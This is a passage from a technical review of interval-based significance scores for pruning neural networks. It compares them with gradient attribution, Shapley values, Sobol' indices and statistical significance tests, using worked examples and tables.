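| Second derivatives | 0.9970 | 0.9025 | 0.9874 | 0.9974 |

Pruning hardly affected the prices, but the unexplained variation in the second derivatives grew about 33-fold. The score doesn't prevent this because it bounds changes in the output, which can be small even when the curvature changes a lot. For example, adding 0.01·sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its second derivative by up to 100.

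The last two columns show the effect of adding derivatives to the training targets. The training loss then also penalizes any difference between the network's slopes with respect to its inputs and the target slopes, so each example specifies how the output should change near an input as well as its value there.

The 13-unit network recovered most of the lost fit when the target slopes came from the large network, and fit slightly better than the large network when they came from the pricing model. It therefore had enough units, and its poor second derivatives came from fitting the weights to prices alone.

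The task also suits extreme pruning. The data came from the Bachelier model, in which each security's price follows a drift plus normally distributed noise. If all seven securities have the same rate of drift, the option's price depends on the inputs only through a single weighted sum, the current value of the basket. One unit in the third layer can represent that sum. For a call option, the price is a smooth ramp in the basket's value, close to the shape of the network's SiLU activation function. A ranking therefore does not have to be very good to prune the network to 13 units on this task, provided that the network is retrained after each round.

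### The missing comparisons

An experiment can show that a ranking works only if it also removes the same number of units from the same network in a different order. Neither study made this comparison with a random order or with rankings by weight magnitude or averaged gradients.

Afghan and Naumann reject averaged gradients because of the computation they require. Zeng and Yeung's method multiplies a hidden unit's sensitivity by the sum of its absolute outgoing weights. Afghan and Naumann object that this method cannot rank inputs and has to prune one layer before moving to the next. These practical objections are reasonable, but they do not establish which method chooses better units.

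Kichler and colleagues list two common criteria for removing weights, the size of the weight and that size times the derivative of the loss. They object that such criteria require going through the training data. This is true of the second, but weight sizes can be compared without data or interval analysis. The study's only control is a small network trained from random weights, which tests whether the surviving weights are a good starting point. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the score chose the right units.

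*Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle* removes weights gradually during training. Accuracy was 92.35% when weights were removed at random and 95.08% when the smallest were removed first. In *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020), removing neurons at random reduced accuracy a lot, while removing the same number per layer by score reduced it only a little. These results suggest that a ranking can matter a great deal, but the second is evidence for a different score.

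Retraining makes such differences harder to see. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) compared seven pruning methods on convolutional networks, where channels correspond to units. None was clearly best, and the advantage of the advanced criteria disappeared after more than about 25 epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining.

*Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) found the same effect when it compared weight magnitudes with a criterion that estimates how much each removal would increase the loss. Pruning by this estimate gave a lower loss immediately afterward, but one epoch of retraining erased the difference. The exception was a fully connected network on MNIST, where the increase in loss from pruning still predicted the error after retraining. That setting is the closest to Afghan and Naumann's, so a comparison on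 their MNIST network might have been informative even after retraining.

Other pruning studies routinely make comparisons of this kind. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) turned an attribution method into a pruning criterion and tested it against other criteria on the same four architectures, after every step of pruning and retraining. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) compares ten methods for removing neurons from fully connected layers, including weight magnitudes, average activation strength and penalties during training. None of the ten uses interval scores. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either Aachen study or a comparison of interval scores with these baselines.

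A small experiment would be useful. It would remove the same number of units from each layer of a trained network according to each ranking, then measure the test error before any retraining. Repeating this with several random removal orders and several trained networks would show the spread. Kichler and colleagues have published their code, so much of the work is already done.

Even then, test error would measure only the average loss on real images, not the worst case over the box that the score bounds.

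### How much the ranking adds to the weights

Weight magnitude is the most important missing baseline because Afghan and Naumann's scores may have reflected little else. Their box spans the whole training set, so their networks are probably near the limit described earlier, where the derivative bounds depend only on the weights.

To see why, suppose that 700 pixels each range from 0 to 1, that a first-layer unit's weights average 0.05 in absolute value, and that positive and negative weights roughly balance. The interval for the weighted sum then has radius 700·0.05·0.5 = 17.5. Over [−17.5, 17.5], the sigmoid covers nearly all of [0, 1], and its slope covers nearly all of [0, 1/4]. Even if the weights were a fifth as large, the unit's enclosure would be about [0.03, 0.97].

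If every hidden unit has an enclosure close to [0, 1], all the widths are close to 1 and no longer affect the order. For a unit in the second hidden layer, the derivative of a raw output is the weight that connects them, so the score reduces to the size of that weight, which can be read off without interval arithmetic. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the score reduces to sums of products of weights along the paths to the output.

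This is an inference, since Afghan and Naumann report neither weights nor widths, but it fits their remark that the connections of insignificant units mostly have very low weights. The inputs probably behave the same way on CIFAR-10, because nearly every colour value is likely to reach both ends of its range somewhere in the 50,000 photographs, which would give all the inputs about the same width.

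A box this wide would also affect the constants that replace the units. A unit with an enclosure of [0, 1] is replaced by the midpoint, 0.5, even if its output stays near 0.05 on almost every real image. This shifts the weighted sums of the next layer on nearly all images, and the shifts from hundreds of units can add up. They might explain part of the jump in error between 80% and 90%, and why retraining, which can correct the biases, repaired so much of it. The failure at 90% is therefore not clear evidence against the ranking.

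Using each unit's average over the training data as the constant would separate the two effects. The guaranteed limit on the error would rise from half the score to as much as the full score, but the typical error would probably be smaller.

### Rescoring after each round

Kichler and colleagues recomputed the scores after every round of pruning. Whether this is necessary depends on how pruning changes the intervals. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) studied these changes for a different purpose in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. They embed trained networks in optimisation problems, where the solver needs a lower and an upper limit for every weighted sum and works faster when these limits are close together.

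The paper offers a proof that setting any weights of a ReLU network to zero, with the others unchanged, never widens an interval. The argument is that each weight adds to the width of a weighted sum, so removing one can only reduce that width, and a ReLU never widens an interval.

The claim is correct for the weighted sums of the first hidden layer, but it can fail after that. Take the unit ReLU(−10x₁ + x₂) with x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [0, 1]:

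| | Weighted sum | Width | Enclosure of the unit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both weights | [−20, −9] | 11 | [0, 0] | 0 |
| Without the weight −10 | [0, 1] | 1 | [0, 1] | 1 |

The interval for the weighted sum narrows, but it also moves from where the ReLU is off to where it is on. The unit's enclosure therefore widens, and so does the interval for the weighted sum of any unit whose only input is this one. The error in the proof is the assumption that the narrower interval lies inside the old one.

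The assumption does hold when everything that the removed weights multiply can be zero. Removing a weight then fixes its contribution at zero, which the old interval already allowed. An input that ranges from 0 to 1 meets this condition, as does any undecided ReLU. This may explain why pruning tightened the limits overall in the more than 1,000 networks that Lastruccio and colleagues tested, even though they retrained the networks, which they point out can widen the limits again. Pruning had the largest effect in deep, narrow networks. In an unpruned network with 20 layers of 102 units, the interval widths grew exponentially with depth, and pruning suppressed this growth.

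Midpoint replacement needs no such condition. The midpoint always lies inside the unit's old enclosure, so every interval in the later layers stays within its old limits. The slope intervals used in the backward pass therefore cannot widen either, so a replacement cannot raise the score of any unit in the same layer or a later one, as long as the weights stay the same.

Scores in earlier layers can still rise, because the removed unit may have been cancelling the effect of another, as in the earlier example y = a − b. This can happen only if the removed unit's contribution to an earlier unit's interval adjoint excludes zero. An undecided ReLU contributes an interval that contains zero, so removing it cannot raise any score. If all the removed units are undecided, the old scores remain valid upper limits for the pruned network. A new analysis may give tighter limits and a different order,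 since some scores fall more than others.

Retraining changes the weights, which invalidates the old bounds. The ranking may change less than the bounds do. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) used gradients and activations to score the 128 channels left in a pruned atomistic model, before and after retraining. The rank correlation was 0.81, and 14 of the top 16 channels stayed in the top 16. However, the next round of pruning removes units from the bottom of the ranking, and agreement at the top is little evidence of agreement there. Rescoring also takes far less computation than retraining.

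## Comparison with gradient-based attribution

When the backward pass runs on ordinary numbers instead of intervals, it computes gradients, which many attribution methods use. These methods differ mainly in where they evaluate the gradient and what they multiply it by. A significance score can be a guaranteed upper limit on the scores from some of these methods, but it cannot replace them.

### The main gradient methods

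The plain gradient is the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ at the given input. A positive value means that a small increase in xᵢ raises the output. Many image tools show only the absolute value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether to keep the sign depends on the data. MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In photographs, a ball produces negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background, so the sign depends more on the contrast than on the object.

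Gradient times input is xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model this equals wᵢxᵢ, the amount the input adds to the output. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball.

Integrated gradients measures change from a baseline x′. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

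IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is therefore the average slope along this line. The attributions add up to the change in output, a property called completeness:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the chain rule. The rate at which f changes along the line is the sum of the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate gives the total change. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. Sarpong and Commey note that using a single point and an all-zero baseline gives gradient times input.

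SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input because gradients can differ sharply between images that look identical. The noise is Gaussian, and they recommend a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the input range. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. According to Sarpong and Commey, the signed average estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, but an average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

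Other methods summarise sensitivities over the training data. Afghan and Naumann wanted to replace Engelbrecht's averaging method, which removes inputs and hidden units whose sensitivity has a variance not significantly different from zero (Engelbrecht, 2001, *A new pruning heuristic based on variance analysis of sensitivity information*). Variance alone cannot distinguish an irrelevant input from one with a large constant slope, since the derivative has zero variance in both cases.

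*A Quantified Sensitivity Measure for Multilayer Perceptron to Input Perturbation* (Zeng and Yeung, 2003) starts from an expected deviation in the inputs and uses approximate formulas to calculate the sensitivity of each neuron and then of the whole network. Zeng and Yeung's 2006 pruning method also measures how far the output deviates, so it captures the effect of finite changes rather than averaging slopes.

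Mirkes (2020), in *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, multiplies each signal by the derivative of the loss with respect to that signal and takes the product's mean or maximum absolute value over the training set. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the signal were 0. With a squared-error loss, the derivative is zero on any example that the network predicts exactly, even if the output depends strongly on the signal.

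| Method | What it measures | Where | Keeps the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope | One input | Yes, unless the user takes absolute values |
| Gradient times input | Slope scaled by the input's value | One input | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from a baseline | Line from baseline to input | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Average nearby slope | Noisy copies of one input | Yes, unless the user takes absolute values |
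| Averaged sensitivity | Typical slope | Training examples | Only in a signed average |
| Significance score | Upper limit on the effect | Whole input box | No |

### A saturated input

Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, to show how the plain gradient can fail. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1.

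- **Plain gradient.** The function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0. Gradient times input is also 0.
- **SmoothGrad.** With σ at 15% of the range [0, 2], or 0.3, a noisy copy falls below 1 only about 0.04% of the time. An average over 50 copies is therefore almost always 0.
- **Integrated gradients.** The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).
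- **Significance score.** Over the box [0, 2], 1 − x lies in [−1, 1], so the ReLU is undecided. The interval adjoint of x is [0, 1] and the score is 2·1 = 2.

The score is twice the largest possible change in the output because it applies the steepest slope to the whole range. However, half the score, or 1, is an exact bound on the error from removing x. Replacing x with its midpoint, 1, fixes the output at 1 and causes an error of 1 at x = 0.

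### Why the score bounds integrated gradients

If the baseline and the input both lie in the input box, the absolute value of an input's integrated-gradients attribution is at most its significance score. The proof has three steps:

1. Every point on the line between x′ and x lies in the box, because each coordinate stays between two permitted values.
2. At each of these points, the slope lies in the interval adjoint of xᵢ. The average slope along the line is therefore at most the largest absolute value in the interval adjoint.
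3. The distance |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| is at most the width of the input's interval.

Multiplying the two limits gives |IGᵢ(x)| ≤ Sᵢ. The two-layer network from Kichler and colleagues reaches this bound. For a baseline of (1, 1) and an input of (10, 10), integrated gradients gives 2.12 and 0.16, which equal the scores because the slopes are constant and both inputs cross their full range.

The proof still holds when the network has ReLU kinks. The line usually crosses them at isolated points, which do not affect the average. If it runs along a kink, any slope in [0, 1] that the software uses there still lies in the slope interval. The bound therefore also covers numerical approximations. In the saturation example, averaging the gradient at x = 0.1, 0.2, …, 2 gives about 0.9 instead of 1, and both values are below 2.

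Sundararajan and colleagues also define path methods, which integrate gradients along paths from the baseline to the input that need not be straight. The bound holds for these methods if each input moves only towards its final value. It also holds for expected gradients, a variant that *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes as using a distribution of baselines, if all the baselines lie in the box.

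That condition can fail in practice. A black image lies in a box built from training data only if each pixel is black in at least one training image.

Gradient times input and SmoothGrad have no such bound. If a temperature lies between 280 and 300 kelvin and the output has a slope of 1, the score is 20, but gradient times input is 300 at the upper limit. SmoothGrad can exceed the bound because its noisy copies of the input can fall outside the box. For example, ReLU(x − 1.1) is flat on [0, 1], so x has a score of 0. At x = 1 with σ = 0.15, about a quarter of the noisy copies exceed 1.1, so SmoothGrad gives an average slope of about 0.25.

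### What the bound loses

A score describes the box as a whole, so it cannot explain a particular prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for nonnegative inputs. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the line from the baseline to the input. For the input (3, 1), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

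Over the box where both inputs range from 0 to 3, each input has an interval adjoint of [0, 1] and a score of 3. These scores are exact, since either input can move the output from 0 to 3 if the other is at 3. But they are the same for both predictions, so they do not identify which input limited the output. Shrinking the box to the region between (0, 0) and (1, 3) makes the scores more specific to that prediction, but x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 3, so x₂ ranks first even though it receives no attribution.

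The score also omits the sign of each input's effect, and the scores do not generally add up to the change in the output. For f = x₁ − x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 1 and −1, which add up to the actual change of 0. Over the unit box, both scores are 1, so their sum is 2. The interval adjoints, [1, 1] and [−1, −1], still show the direction of each effect. For any baseline x′ and input x in the box, the integrated-gradients attribution IGᵢ lies in the interval (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·[dᵢ], where [dᵢ] is the interval adjoint. If [dᵢ] excludes zero, it determines the sign of IGᵢ whenever xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ.

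Sundararajan and colleagues judge attribution methods by axioms, or properties that every method should have. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires a method to give equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy this axiom, but interval scores do not because they depend on how the network computes its output. For example, when two copies of an input cancel, the gradient is correctly 0 but the interval score can be positive.

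Another axiom requires an input to have a nonzero attribution if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the prediction. The plain gradient fails this in the saturation example. The score satisfies it whenever both points lie in the box, because integrated gradients then equals the change in output and the score is at least as large. The axioms alone do not determine which method to use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that the axioms uniquely identify integrated gradients, and offer several new sets of axioms to do so.

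### One pass or an average over the data

Afghan and Naumann are right that one interval analysis takes far fewer passes than averaging derivatives over every training example. The saving is smaller if the user averages over a random sample, because the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, regardless of the full dataset's size.

An interval analysis gives the largest absolute slope over the input range, or in larger networks only an upper limit on it, and does not compute averages. For y = x² with x spread evenly over [−1, 1], it gives the largest absolute slope, 2, but not the mean slope, 0, or the mean absolute slope, 1.

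That upper limit also applies to the averages. If the largest absolute value in an interval adjoint is 0.01, the mean absolute slope over any data in the box is at most 0.01. A limit of 10 allows any mean from 0 to 10, so the interval pass can prove that a typical sensitivity is small but not that it is large.

The largest slope observed on real examples is a lower limit on the largest slope in the box, and the interval adjoint gives an upper limit. If the two limits are close, the interval bound is tight. If they are far apart, either the bound is loose or the examples missed the steepest region.

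### Statistical significance

In statistics, an input is significant if the data provide evidence that the outcome depends on it. Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, built a test of this kind from derivatives. They assume that the outcome is Y = f₀(X) + noise, where f₀ is an unknown function, and define

λⱼ = average of (∂f₀/∂xⱼ)² over the data distribution

Squaring the derivatives prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The null hypothesis, λⱼ = 0, is that input j has no effect. The test fits a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and averages its squared derivative with respect to input j over the data. The input counts as significant at the 5% level if this average exceeds the 95th percentile of its distribution under the null hypothesis. *AGOP as Explanation* mentions a framework called xRFM that ranks features by the diagonal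 of the averaged gradient outer product, whose entries are the same average squared derivatives.

Horel and Giesecke tried the test on simulated data from the formula

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + noise

where eight independent inputs range from −1 to 1 and X₈ has no effect. The table shows the average squared slope of their trained network and the increase in loss when they refitted it without the input. The last two columns follow from the formula itself, without the noise.

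| Input | Average squared slope | Loss increase without it | Significance score | Largest change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.31 | 0.089 | 4 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃ | 0.33 | 0.112 | 2 | 2 |
| X₄ | 0.27 | 0.021 | 1.68 | 0.46 |
| X₅, X₆ | 0.48 | 0.130 | 5.44 | 2.35 |
| X₇ | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X₈ | 0.000004 | 0.000003 | 0 | 0 |

The average squared slope ranks X₁ first, and the significance score ranks it just below X₅ and X₆, but the largest change from X₁ is smaller than that from X₂ or X₃. Both derivative measures rate X₁ highly because X₁² is steep at both ends of the range, but the fall on one side of zero cancels the rise on the other. In this example, ranking the inputs by loss increase gives the same order as ranking them by largest change.

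In all 250 simulated datasets, the test found X₁ to X₇ significant, even though X₇ can change the outcome by at most 0.2. For the irrelevant X₈, the result depended on how Horel and Giesecke approximated the expected values under the null hypothesis. With one approximation, the test wrongly found X₈ significant in 35% of the datasets, far above the intended 5%, and with another it never did. The theory behind the test describes the limit of ever larger samples and networks, so it does not guarantee the error rate for a given sample.

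They also applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, and list only four of the 68 variables as insignificant. With that much data, nearly every variable passes, so the size of the statistic is more informative than the test result. The statistic was largest for the last sale price (1.640), the land area (1.615) and the month of sale (1.340).

Mandel and Barnett (2024), in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, use permutations instead of large-sample theory. They compute the mean squared derivative for an input, then shuffle that input's values among the observations, which removes any link between the input and the outcome. They train a new network on the shuffled data and compute the statistic again. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled results that exceed the original. Their simulations used 500 permutations, which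 means training 500 extra networks for each input tested.

Shuffling an input also removes its link to the other inputs. With independent inputs, Mandel and Barnett measured a false-positive rate of 5%, as intended. The rate rose to 9% at an average correlation of 0.13 between inputs, and to 32% at 0.60. They recommend the test only for inputs that are nearly independent.

They also test whether the derivative is constant, which would mean the association is linear. In data on concussion in teenagers, a headache rating was clearly associated with the total symptom score (p < 0.001), but the test found no evidence of a nonlinear association (p = 0.64). This is correct, since the total is a sum that includes the headache rating.

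Unlike a statistical significance test, an interval score describes one trained network with fixed weights and involves no probability. If a network has overfitted and responds strongly to an input that is pure noise, that input's score should be high, even though a well-calibrated test of whether the input affects the outcome should find it insignificant about 95% of the time. More data can make a very small effect statistically significant, but it changes a score only by changing the trained weights or the box.

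A test result therefore does not justify removing an input from a trained network. An insignificant input may still change the output at some points in the input space, and the test does not bound the error from removing it.

### How faithful gradient attributions are

An attribution is faithful if the inputs or units it ranks highly strongly influence the output. Researchers usually check this by changing the top-ranked inputs and measuring the effect. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that such changes can produce unnatural images, so the output may fall only because the images are unlike the training data.

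*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares gradient methods on images. The table shows two of its measures. The pointing game checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object, and pixel flipping tracks the network's output as the top-ranked pixels are changed.

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 |
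| Integrated gradients, black baseline, 100 steps | 0.635 | 5.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.727 | 5.29 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 0.789 | 5.17 |

DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, measures change from a baseline, but it passes finite differences rather than slopes back through the layers. On pixel flipping, the uncertainty ranges of the plain gradient (5.78 to 6.04) and integrated gradients (5.69 to 5.96) overlap, so completeness did not clearly improve faithfulness. SmoothGrad did better than both (5.02 to 5.31).

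The ranking of attribution methods can change with the task. *NeurFlow* (2025) tested methods for weighting the connections between groups of neurons, and integrated gradients reached higher correlations than SmoothGrad. Results also depend on the choice of baseline. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) combined integrated gradients with SmoothGrad's noise and averaged the result over six baselines. On an overlap measure, this did worse than SmoothGrad for four of seven image networks when the baselines were weighted equally, but better for all seven when the better baselines got more weight.

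For language models, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method locates the components that matter for a task. It keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others' values with values from a different input, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best.

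*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the benchmark's two summary measures, CPR and CMD. CPR is the average faithfulness over all numbers of components kept, and CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, the full model's value. If faithfulness is 0.5 for half of the numbers of components kept and 1.5 for the rest, CPR is 1 but CMD is 0.5. Keeping only components that increase the output can raise CPR by pushing faithfulness above 1. CMD would be a fairer test of the significance score, which is unsigned and so cannot distinguish these components from ones that decrease the output.

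The interval bounds could in principle guarantee a result on such a test. If the replacement values come from an input in the box, they lie in the units' enclosures, and replacing any set of units changes the output by at most the sum of their scores. A small sum would prove that the remaining components reproduce the behaviour. Current interval bounds are probably far too loose to prove this for networks as large as language models.

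## Comparison with sampling-based attribution

Sampling-based methods run the network on changed inputs and record how the output changes. They need no derivatives, so they also work on networks with step functions or rounding. Their results describe only the inputs they tested.

### Occlusion and permutation importance

Occlusion replaces one input with a reference value x′ᵢ and records the change in the output:

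Oᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = x′ᵢ)

Occlusion replaces one input at a time with a reference value, which takes one evaluation per input and one for the original. On images, the user normally covers a patch of pixels instead of a single one. Because the other inputs keep their values, occlusion doesn't detect redundancy between inputs. For f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a reference value of 0, replacing either input leaves the output at 1, so both inputs get a score of zero.

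Permutation importance describes a dataset instead of one prediction. The user shuffles the values of input i among the examples and measures how much the average loss L rises:

PIᵢ = average of L(f(x with xᵢ shuffled), y) − average of L(f(x), y)

Repeating the shuffle reduces the noise in the result. Because the method measures the loss, it can miss inputs that the network uses without benefit. An input that is pure noise has an expected importance of zero on new data, however strongly the output responds to it.

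### Sampled Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with redundancy by removing an input from many different subsets. Let v(T) be the output when the inputs in T have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |T|!·(n − |T| − 1)!/n! · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over all subsets T that do not contain i. Each term in square brackets is a marginal contribution, and the weights add up to 1.

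The Shapley value of input i is also the average change in the output when input i switches from its baseline to its actual value, taken over all orders of switching the inputs one at a time. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the input switched first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of its n inputs. Permutation sampling instead draws random orders of the inputs, and each order gives one contribution for every input from n + 1 evaluations. Shapley values also solve a weighted least-squares problem, and KernelSHAP fits that regression to a sample of subsets. Sarpong and Commey note that permutation sampling is unbiased but regression often needs fewer samples.

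### Total Sobol' indices

Sobol' indices divide up the variance of the output. The total index of an input is the share of variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are fixed:

Vᵢ = E[Var(f(x) | all inputs except xᵢ)]
total index = Vᵢ / Var(f(x))

For independent inputs, Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, restate a formula that avoids the nested average:

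Vᵢ = ½·E[(f(x) − f(x with xᵢ redrawn))²]

To estimate the influence of input i by sampling, the user draws N random points, redraws that input at each one, and averages half the squared change in the output. Kucherenko and Song count N(d + 1) evaluations for d inputs (*Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, 2016). Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues consider this number unacceptable for models with many inputs, typically more than ten (*Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, 2012).

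The expected permutation importance of input i is 2Vᵢ if the inputs are independent, the loss is the squared error, and the true answers equal the network's output plus independent noise with mean zero.

### A rare but influential region

Sampled extremes bound a true range from inside, and interval bounds enclose it from outside. Together they bracket it. The bracket can be very wide, as this network shows, with both inputs uniform on [0, 1]:

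y = 0.5·x₂ + ReLU(1000·x₁ − 999)

The ReLU is active only when x₁ exceeds 0.999, where it rises from 0 to 1. The chance that 500 independent samples all miss this region is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If they do, any method that relies on those samples assigns x₁ an attribution of exactly zero. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires about 3,000 samples. Seeing no effect in 500 samples implies, with 95% confidence, that the active region has a probability below about 0.6%, but it doesn't limit the size of the effect inside that region.

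The interval method cannot miss the region where x₁ affects the output, but it overestimates the effect. The interval adjoint of x₁ is [0, 1000], which gives a score of 1,000, although x₁ can change the output by at most 1. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.999 gives a score of 0 for the left piece and 0.001·1000 = 1 for the right, for a total of 1, which matches the true effect.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
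|---|---|---|
| Occlusion and Shapley value at (0.5, 0.5), baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.016 | 0.984 |
| Largest change | 1 | 0.5 |
| Significance score | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Significance score after splitting | 1 | 0.5 |

The interval pass can also show where to sample. Since the interval adjoint of x₁ contains no negative values, the output never falls as x₁ rises, so for a fixed x₂ the largest difference in output is between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1. Evaluating the output at those two points gives a difference of 1. This lower bound equals the upper bound from splitting, so the largest change from varying x₁ is exactly 1.

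Riehme and Naumann proposed random sampling as a backup for programs without usable derivatives and as a check on the interval analysis. They also used sampled ranges of values and derivatives instead of guaranteed ones, so they could apply the same significance criterion. A score computed from sampled ranges is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower limit on the true effect. In the example, the true effect is 1, but the score is 0 when the samples miss the region and close to 1,000 when they hit it.

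### Why the score bounds Shapley values

If the actual input and the baseline both lie in the input box, the Shapley value of an input xᵢ is at most its significance score S in absolute value. Each marginal contribution is the change in output between two points that differ only in xᵢ. The other inputs take a mixture of actual and baseline values, and the box contains every such mixture, so both points lie in it. Changing xᵢ alone within the box changes the output by at most S. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, so its absolute value is also at most S.

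The same argument covers interventional Shapley values, which average over many baselines, as long as every baseline lies in the box. It also covers Banzhaf values, which weight the subsets equally. Occlusion of one input is a single marginal contribution, so S bounds it too. For a patch of several inputs, the bound is the sum of their scores.

Every marginal contribution of input i lies in (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·[dᵢ], where [dᵢ] is the interval adjoint. If [dᵢ] excludes zero, it therefore determines the sign of the attribution, as it does for integrated gradients, even when a noisy estimate has the opposite sign.

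The bound fails for conditional Shapley values, which replace missing inputs with values drawn from their distribution given the known ones. Adding one input to the known set can therefore change several others at once. Suppose that f = x₁ and that x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Knowing x₂ then reveals x₁, so x₂ receives half the credit for the prediction, although its significance score is 0. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, prefer the interventional version because it takes less computation and is easier to interpret.

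For hidden units in one layer, the argument works if the reference values come from the units' enclosures and the interval adjoints come from the plain backward pass.

### Why the score bounds Sobol' variance

The score limits the unnormalised total variance Vᵢ. With all other inputs fixed, the output stays within a range of width S as xᵢ varies, so its variance is at most S²/4. It reaches this limit when it takes each end value of the range half the time. Averaging over the other inputs cannot raise the limit, so Vᵢ ≤ S²/4.

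If xᵢ is uniform and independent of the other inputs, the limit is three times lower. Let C be the largest absolute value in the interval adjoint and w the width of the input's interval, so that S = w·C. Redrawing xᵢ as x*ᵢ changes the output by at most C·|xᵢ − x*ᵢ|, and therefore

Vᵢ ≤ ½·C²·E[(xᵢ − x*ᵢ)²] = C²·Var(xᵢ) = C²·w²/12 = S²/12

Sobol' and Kucherenko prove the same result for inputs on [0, 1], where w = 1 and S = C. They bound the total index by C²/12 divided by the output's variance, and show that a linear function reaches this bound, so the constant 12 cannot be improved. For other independent inputs, they replace 1/12 with the variance of xᵢ. That variance is at most w²/4, so the numerator of the bound is again at most S²/4.

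Their theorem also has a lower limit, which uses the smallest absolute slope instead of the largest. In the two-layer network from Kichler and colleagues, the slopes are constant, so the upper and lower limits are equal. If both inputs are uniform on [1, 10], V is about 0.38 for x₁ and 0.002 for x₂, and x₁ accounts for 99.4% of the output's variance. The interval pass gives these figures without sampling.

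After splitting, the summed score S still limits the output's range, so S²/4 remains a valid bound on the variance, but S²/12 does not. For example, a function might be 0 up to x = 0.5, climb to 1 by x = 0.501, and then stay at 1. Splitting at both kinks gives a summed score of 1, so S²/12 is about 0.083, but the variance is almost 0.25 because the output is nearly always 0 or 1.

The halved error bound for midpoint replacement has the same limitation. In the rare-region example, setting x₁ to 0.5 causes an error of 1 at x₁ = 1, which equals the whole summed score and is therefore twice the bound.

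### Average importance and worst-case influence

A score can be large when none of the measures it bounds is large, so ranking by the score can give a different order from ranking by one of those measures, even when every number is exact.

In the rare-region example, fixing x₁ at 0.5 causes a root-mean-square error of 0.018 and a largest error of 1. Fixing x₂ at 0.5 causes a root-mean-square error of 0.144 and a largest error of 0.25. Fixing x₁ is therefore better for typical accuracy but worse for the worst case.

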